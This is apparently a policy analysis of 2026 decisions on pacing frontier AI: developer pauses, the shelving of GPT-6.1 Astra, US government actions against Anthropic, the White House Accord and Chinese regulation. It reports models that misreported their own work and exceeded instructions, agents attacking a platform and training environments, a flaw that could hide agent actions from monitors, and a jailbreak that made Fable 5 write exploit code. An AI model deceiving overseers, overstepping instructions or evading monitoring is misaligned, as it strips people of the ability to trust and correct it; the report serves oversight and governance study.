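| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deceptive and unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | One release, planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |
| Anthropic's delay of its next flagship model | No incident, but a decision to require stronger safeguards | The first and largest stage of training | At least six weeks, from November to January |

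OpenAI announced its two-week summer pause on August 18, after it had ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research, and estimates that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Smaller training runs continued during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own work.

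OpenAI set the safety threshold for its Astra model, tested the model against it and decided that the model could go on sale. The company's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it might have reached that level, and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged the new safeguards good enough for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time.

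The September pause was shorter but broader. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI used it to have AI agents attack its training environments. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still had some internet connection. OpenAI resumed training without internet access on October 1, but did not say so publicly for more than three weeks.

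GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than its predecessor but also more deceptive in tests, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes misreported what it had done, or went beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to delay the release to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, but that doesn't show who made it. The next version came out in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for an improved model than OpenAI had planned.

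Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the last of these delays. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted they would make up for some of the lost time. He promised to extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress on security by January.

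Unless Anthropic extends its delay, none of the halts of known length will have lasted longer than the roughly seven weeks that a developer typically leads Epoch AI's index. They show that developers can stop some of their work for days or weeks and stay in business, but not that one could stop for a year. By the earlier rule that a halt delays the frontier by no more than the developer's lead, OpenAI's 11-day halt delayed it by at most 11 days.

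### Checking the companies' accounts

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. Their accounts are most credible when they admit something embarrassing and others could contradict them. For example, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations could dispute a false description. Claims about what a company gave up by pausing are much harder to check, and a company that wants credit for its caution has a reason to exaggerate.

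OpenAI let two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face attack. In a separate trial, the groups found a weakness in its systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR also said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The groups can expose mistakes, but they work at OpenAI's invitation and cannot stop a training run.

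The public record is also incomplete, and the gaps are hard to correct for. OpenAI did not confirm that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until The Wall Street Journal had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Developers may have cancelled other models without anyone outside noticing. They may also have overruled staff who wanted to cancel one, which a company is even less likely to announce. The known cases therefore show that developers sometimes exercise restraint, but not how often they choose it when they have the chance.

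### How rivals limit restraint

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a policy in which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A good argument for the change is that a halt by a company with no lead barely delays the frontier and may put a rival with worse safeguards there instead. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and when leads last only weeks, it could nearly always conclude that its lead is insignificant. The revision is the clearest sign that competition limits what a frontier developer will promise. Anthropic's later pauses are evidence that it will sometimes do more than it has promised if the halt is short or partial.

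Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, separated what Anthropic could do alone from what it could not. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, but committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Rivalry may have encouraged caution here, because neither company wanted to look less careful than the other. However, accepting evaluators harms a developer much less than falling behind would, so the example provides little evidence about whether rivals would copy a long pause.

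By the end of November both companies were asking for common rules. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) summarises an essay in which OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive thresholds of ability. It favoured setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Amodei went further and asked for a federal law requiring companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. A regulator could also ban the release of a model it considered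 too dangerous.

These complaints about competition are partly self-serving. They give developers an excuse to continue, and rules that large companies can afford might keep smaller ones out. But a company that only wanted an excuse would be unlikely to ask for a regulator with the power to ban its products. The simplest reading is that the developers' leaders would like to go more slowly but think they can't unless their competitors do too.

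### Who decides inside a developer

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, accusing him of not being consistently candid with the board. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, but it had no seat on the board. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

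OpenAI's board initiated Altman's dismissal, and nobody had a legal right to veto it. Microsoft and the employees would have scored zero on the Shapley-Shubik index of voting power. But together they could move to another company most of what made OpenAI valuable, leaving the directors in charge of a firm that might soon have had no staff. The board could dismiss Altman but had almost no discretion to keep him out. The attempt still had a lasting effect, because most of the directors who opposed him lost their seats.

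This dispute was about a chief executive, so it is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a particular model. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI, which announced in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors barely explained the dismissal in 2023. Employees who would resign to keep a popular leader might accept a three-month delay to a release, particularly if the board explained its reasons.

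After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned only about a quarter of the shares in the business, but it appoints the directors and can remove them. OpenAI agreed terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that give the foundation's Safety and Security Committee formal power to halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI's published accounts of the summer pause use "we" throughout, so readers cannot tell whether the committee, Altman or a research manager made the decision.

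Anthropic has a different arrangement, in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, was created to choose a majority of its directors. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so it now also has to deal with stock market investors.

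A few shareholders control the other leading developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. A revolt like the one at OpenAI could still hurt these companies, but no board could dismiss Zuckerberg or Musk against his will. One person's views on risk may therefore matter more at Meta or SpaceX than at OpenAI.

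Safety staff have influence but little protection. Researchers' concerns helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market in September. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that Korbak said the company told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Korbak rejects that explanation and wrote on social media that talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes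 OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, management could remove the people who were raising concerns about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. Anthropic has since given METR staff access similar to an employee's, but it withholds model designs from them too. Those designs are valuable trade secrets, but they may also determine whether anyone can monitor the next generation of models. Keeping them secret leaves few outside checks on which designs the developers' leaders choose.

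### Models that matter before release

The public notices when a developer releases a model, but a model can affect the world while only its developer uses it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test and were not on sale. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Volunteers who maintain software for checking proofs said they had formally verified the proof.

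The most important internal use is probably AI research itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. This is work that Anthropic rates AL4, meaning that Claude takes the lead and people supervise. Anthropic chose the definition, collected the data and used its own models to make the ratings, but even if the estimate were considerably wrong, the increase would still be rapid.

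The figure does not mean that research is 26 percent faster. Suppose it measured the time people would have needed, and that Claude's share now took no time while everything else took as long as before. The same work would then take 74 percent as long, so research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain would be smaller because supervision takes time and experiments have to wait for compute, but Claude may also help with the work it does not lead, which would make the gain larger.

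Shelving a release does little about this. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. That suggests a model could fail the test for release and still be acceptable for research. The September pause lasted only 11 days, but it may have been the more consequential decision because it stopped OpenAI's own staff from using its frontier models.

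Exame also relays an Axios report, based on interviews with more than two dozen people, that OpenAI and Anthropic have debated keeping future frontier models internal or halting the training of more advanced ones. Neither had adopted such a policy for the whole next generation of models. Keeping a model internal would protect the public from its misuse, but it would also prevent rivals from training on its answers while the developer used it to build the next one. The developer's lead could then grow well beyond a few weeks. This would give it more time to pause safely, but outsiders would find it harder to know whether it had paused.

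## Decisions the US government made about frontier developers

In 2026, US officials intervened in who could use frontier models and on what terms, though they did not order the pauses that developers made that year. Officials blacklisted Anthropic as a military supplier, forced two of its models offline for 18 days, and then endorsed an agreement that leaves most safety work to the companies.

### Five tools and their limits

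| Tool | What it lets officials do | Main limit | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Set terms for government contracts or exclude a supplier | Companies can turn down government work | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic |
| Security clearances | Decide which companies may do classified work | They matter only to companies that want such work | Anthropic already had a top-secret clearance when its dispute with the Pentagon began |
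| Defense Production Act | Make companies accept contracts needed for national defence | Experts dispute how far it reaches | The defence secretary threatened to use it |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners receive a technology | Using a model over the internet may not count as an export | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models |
| Informal pressure | Ask for something the law does not require | The company can refuse | The administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |

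Procurement and security clearances give the government influence only over companies that want government work, and they constrain the government too. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months of vetting, so the Pentagon cannot quickly replace a cleared supplier with an uncleared one. Export controls are harsher because they can cut a company off from its private customers, and violating them can bring criminal penalties.

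The Defense Production Act is potentially the strongest of the five. Under the plan Hastings-Woodhouse describes, shareholders would still own a developer, but officials would decide whom it served and what happened to its compute. This would amount to nationalisation without a change of ownership. Officials threatened to use the Act in 2026 but did not, so that year's disputes did not settle whether it can force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions.

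### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

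In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

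Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to the military and essential to it.

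Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won a first ruling in California on March 26, but on April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while it waited, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

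The California judge, Rita Lin, gave her final ruling on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. Pentagon officials had argued that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery, but by August they had backed away from this claim, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access. Lin also pointed out that immediately after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here".

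The Washington court ruled the opposite way on September 25, by two votes to one. The law that Lin applied covers only adversaries who might sabotage a system. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product's design, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought its motive irrelevant. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

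The two courts disagreed less about the facts than their rulings suggest. Anthropic cannot alter a model that the Pentagon already has, but it decides how to train the next one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a company makes operations uncertain when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

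Hegseth and Trump initiated the exclusion. Anthropic could have prevented it by accepting the terms, and Lin stopped the parts that went furthest beyond military work. Either side could walk away from the contract, but neither could impose its terms on the other. It is less clear how much difference the dispute made. If Hegseth was right that other suppliers would accept all lawful uses, Anthropic's refusal had more effect on whose models the military uses than on what it does with them. The ban did not ruin Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), though Lin's first ruling may have reassured them.

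### A review that developers may decline

In May the White House prepared an executive order under which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the following afternoon, but the signing did not happen. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, blame a few last-minute calls, even though the draft would not have compelled anyone to participate. The law firm Jones Walker says the caller was David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Trump complained that the order would be an obstacle when the United States was already ahead of China.

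The president signed a revised version of the order on June 2. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) finds two notable changes. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and the signed order allows 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Sacks seems to have delayed the order by 12 days and may have helped to shorten the review.

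Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, then determines which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can volunteer to give the government early access and to choose the first outside users with officials. The order expressly does not authorise the government to require a licence to develop or release a model.

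On the Shapley-Shubik index, a government whose consent nobody needs has no power. Just Security argues that the order could matter more in practice. The 30 days run before a model goes to trusted partners, not before it goes to the public, and those partners might keep their privileged access indefinitely. The order could therefore give officials a say over a developer's customers for much longer than a month, but only if the developer chose to join.

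The order's promise not to require licences applies only to its section on the voluntary review, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, and it used them ten days after the order.

Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the testing framework. They finalised it in August but had not published it by September 10. It makes sense to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for them. But officials also withheld the procedure, so outsiders could not tell whether they treated every company alike.

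### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that no foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, could use either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

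The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, but later statements largely establish what prompted them. Researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the letter, Anthropic complained that the government had described the technique only verbally.

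At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken concerns about the models to the White House. Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

It is unclear whether the Amazon report justified a suspension. Anthropic says that less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even its older Haiku 4.5. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

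When the committee asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's team for testing frontier models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers already thought so on June 12, someone else must have made the case for the suspension. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) mentions concerns from NSA reviewers and Amazon executives.

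Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said such letters do not need their approval.

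The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China. The letter, however, covered foreigners of every nationality. A more basic problem arises inside the United States, where giving technology to a foreigner counts as an export only if the company releases the technology itself. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights or the code.

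The government's best reply is that distillation lets rivals learn from a model's answers, so access gradually gives the technology away. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because, under the same regulations, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Anthropic disagreed but complied the same day, and then negotiated. It had sued the Pentagon after refusing terms that went against its principles, but this time it could offer a better safeguard instead. Defying Lutnick could have brought criminal charges, and a court victory months later would not have recovered the lost sales. The company was also preparing to go public, and few investors would want shares in a company that was fighting the government. Another firm, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23,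 but the controls ended a week later.

Lutnick retreated in two steps. On June 26 he let selected organisations use Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

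On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models but reserved the right to restore them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but also blocks harmless requests more often.

Lutnick gave the order, prompted by Amazon's researchers, and Trump could have overruled him. The administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Anthropic might have avoided the order by doing so. If Anthropic's tests were right, the suspension prevented little harm, because attackers could have found the same flaws with other models. Meanwhile, some defenders lost their best tool for two weeks or more.

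The suspension probably had a larger effect on later negotiations. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that developers who ignore the process in the June order now know his bureau can restrict who receives their models. A company that declines the voluntary review now has to consider that it might receive a letter like Anthropic's. That threat may work even if a court would rule against the government, since few companies could wait for the ruling.

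### Requests and approved customers

The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Refusing a request carries no legal penalty, but OpenAI had just seen the government restrict the models of Anthropic, its main rival. The effect of this informal pressure is difficult to measure because, when a developer limits a release after such a request, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was persuaded, was frightened or had planned to do so anyway.

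On July 17 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was now dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

Both descriptions could be accurate. No licence requirement remained after June 30, and the June order invites developers to choose partners together with officials. But there is fairly good evidence that officials had a real veto over Mythos. According to Jones Walker, the administration blocked an expansion of Glasswing on April 30. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after government approval, and that it was still coordinating with officials about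 the others.

The evidence on OpenAI is thinner, and its later conduct with Astra suggests that the company made the release decision itself. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the model's hacking ability and presented the decision to release it as its own, although officials may have influenced that decision in private.

### The Accord and its deadlines

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into computer systems without permission. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent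 committee of the board oversees both.

The arrangement resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and an audit committee, but the law sets the standards for accounts and punishes fraud. The Accord's signatories will meet to set their own standards, and the text suggests only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Trump described the approach as "self-policing". President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies in 2023.

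Much of this would probably have happened without the Accord. Many developers already had internal safety teams, and two weeks earlier Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. The Accord could make more of a difference at companies that had promised less, but an independent committee is weakest where one shareholder controls the board, as at Meta.

On December 3 the companies met administration officials and agreed on deadlines, which CNA lists from a White House statement. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will set up its controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due on January 31, 2027, so some companies may hire auditors before the standards are agreed. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. Officials could have refused such loose terms, and any company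 could have refused to sign. Without the meeting, the Accord would have had no deadlines that outsiders could check, but companies still face no legal penalty for missing them.

### Who decides inside the government

Trump personally made several of the largest decisions, and they have been inconsistent. He banned Anthropic from government work, called off a mild executive order after a phone call, and signed a shorter version 12 days later. He has been much more consistent in refusing to slow AI development. In May he objected that even a voluntary review could interfere with the US lead over China. On the day he signed the Accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Officials who want a compulsory pause would have to change his mind or wait for another president.

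On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. The force has until February 12, 2027, 120 days after its first meeting on October 15, to settle how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

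Two of the four leaders hold security posts, and those two have the most important jobs. Clayton runs the working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Michael is building the system through which developers will report break-ins, jailbreaks and other incidents. He also negotiated with Anthropic over its terms of use and wrote the memorandum that justified blacklisting it. Developers may therefore hesitate to tell him everything, although such a system needs early, candid reports above all.

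The Force's leaders warned companies that late reports and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". Yet at its first meeting the Force discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on threats to computer systems and infrastructure, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on how to control models and hold companies accountable. The Force is also less like a spy agency than Clayton's title suggests. He is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which may help explain his interest in an agreement that relies on auditors and board committees.

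Economic officials have been just as important as security officials. The Treasury leads an effort under the June order to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and shares responsibility for the voluntary review with the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security. Commerce Secretary Lutnick stopped a launch, although the review gave no one the power to do so. The government has also acted inconsistently. While the Pentagon was defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court, officials were discussing how to use Mythos in other sensitive work.

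Technical evaluators have less power than any of these groups. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, but the process that applies to those models is voluntary. CAISI tests models and safeguards, but the available evidence suggests that its favourable opinion of Fable's safeguards either came too late or did not prevail.

### Expertise in the companies

Government evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable, and Anthropic built the filter that fixed it. In its June 30 commitments, Anthropic offered government testers its technical staff, a large allocation of compute, and evaluations and tools they could use across the industry. These resources will probably improve the tests, but they also mean a developer can help choose what officials measure and how.

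The Pentagon's case against Anthropic is the best evidence of the harm a lack of expertise can do. The department based a national security designation largely on a false claim that there was a backdoor, which it had to abandon in court. Perhaps the political decision came first and no expert could have changed it. But people who knew how the Pentagon received and ran the model could have told Michael that his main argument was wrong.

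The government has some expertise of its own. The NSA probably knows more than any developer about how foreign states attack computer systems, and the June order expanded a programme for hiring cybersecurity specialists. A government needs little expertise to switch a model off, but much more to judge when the danger justifies doing so, or to write conditions that make a model safer and that a company cannot easily evade.

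### Security control or self-policing

The year's events can be read as a shift of control to security officials. The NSA classifies models, the director of national intelligence chairs the Force, and officials can influence who gets the most dangerous hacking tools. Just Security's essay on the June order describes it as part of a "Chokepoint State", a government that rules by controlling points others need to pass through. This would be partial nationalisation without ownership, in which officials approve a developer's customers, test its models first and borrow its staff, while shareholders bear the costs.

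The other reading is that the government has endorsed self-policing. Trump used the term, the review is optional, the companies hire their own auditors, and the Force's first meeting discussed no new rules. On this view, the June suspension was an outburst, and when it ended, Anthropic's models went back on sale with a better filter and some promises.

Each reading fits some of the decisions. Security officials gained real influence over early access to models that are unusually good at hacking, partly because companies learned in June what might happen if they refused. Developers still make almost all the decisions about training. None of these federal actions required a company to stop a training run, abandon a design that people might be unable to monitor, or limit its internal use of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic did some of these things voluntarily.

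This is also quite different from the government project Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted. The Pentagon spent 2026 removing one of the leading developers from its supply chain. However, a serious attack or a new president could quickly change the government's approach. The June suspension took one letter and about 90 minutes, and the Commerce Department has kept the option of sending another.

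## China and other governments

After the US government, China's is the most likely to make consequential decisions about advanced AI, because China is the only other country with several developers near the frontier. It has much more formal authority over its AI companies than Washington has over American ones. The European Union has wide legal powers over the largest models, and a few smaller states have money, electricity or factories that developers need. Despite this power, most of these governments have so far had little effect on what developers do.

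### How the party-state directs Chinese developers

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The models' answers must uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

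China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company uses only internally or for research. Registration therefore doesn't let Beijing block a training run, although it can decide what a chatbot may tell Chinese users about Tiananmen Square.

Chinese state investment in AI is smaller than one might expect. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). A month later Alibaba alone promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. But the Communist Party and the government it runs can gain influence without much money. A state-backed investor holds only 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary, yet appoints one of its three directors.

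Officials also try to keep people and technology in the country. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2025 they told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, though they did not ban such trips. In July 2026 they discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology a national security offence and limiting who may fund Chinese start-ups, according to a Reuters report summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). These were proposals, which officials may never have adopted.

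### Manus and DeepSeek

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents whose founders had started in China and moved the business to Singapore. China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal in January. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. Both companies wanted the deal, so the order passes the counterfactual test. It had little effect on frontier AI, because Manus built its agents on other companies' models. The larger effect may be on Chinese founders, who now know that moving abroad may not leave them free to sell their companies.

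In 2025, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer known for its open-weight models, to train its next model on Huawei's chips, according to the Financial Times, which cited unnamed people. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training runs kept hitting technical problems. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for answering users. The officials gave way because Huawei's chips were not good enough, which they could not have changed by order.

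Beijing therefore seems better at stopping companies than at making them succeed. It could keep ByteDance and Tencent from importing as many H200s as they wanted, but it could not supply them with an equally good Chinese chip.

### Open-weight models and the draft export controls

President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must encourage open source. Some observers concluded that Beijing would let companies keep publishing their best models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next theme was security and controllability. Webster thinks the government wants both open source and control, and has not decided how to balance them.

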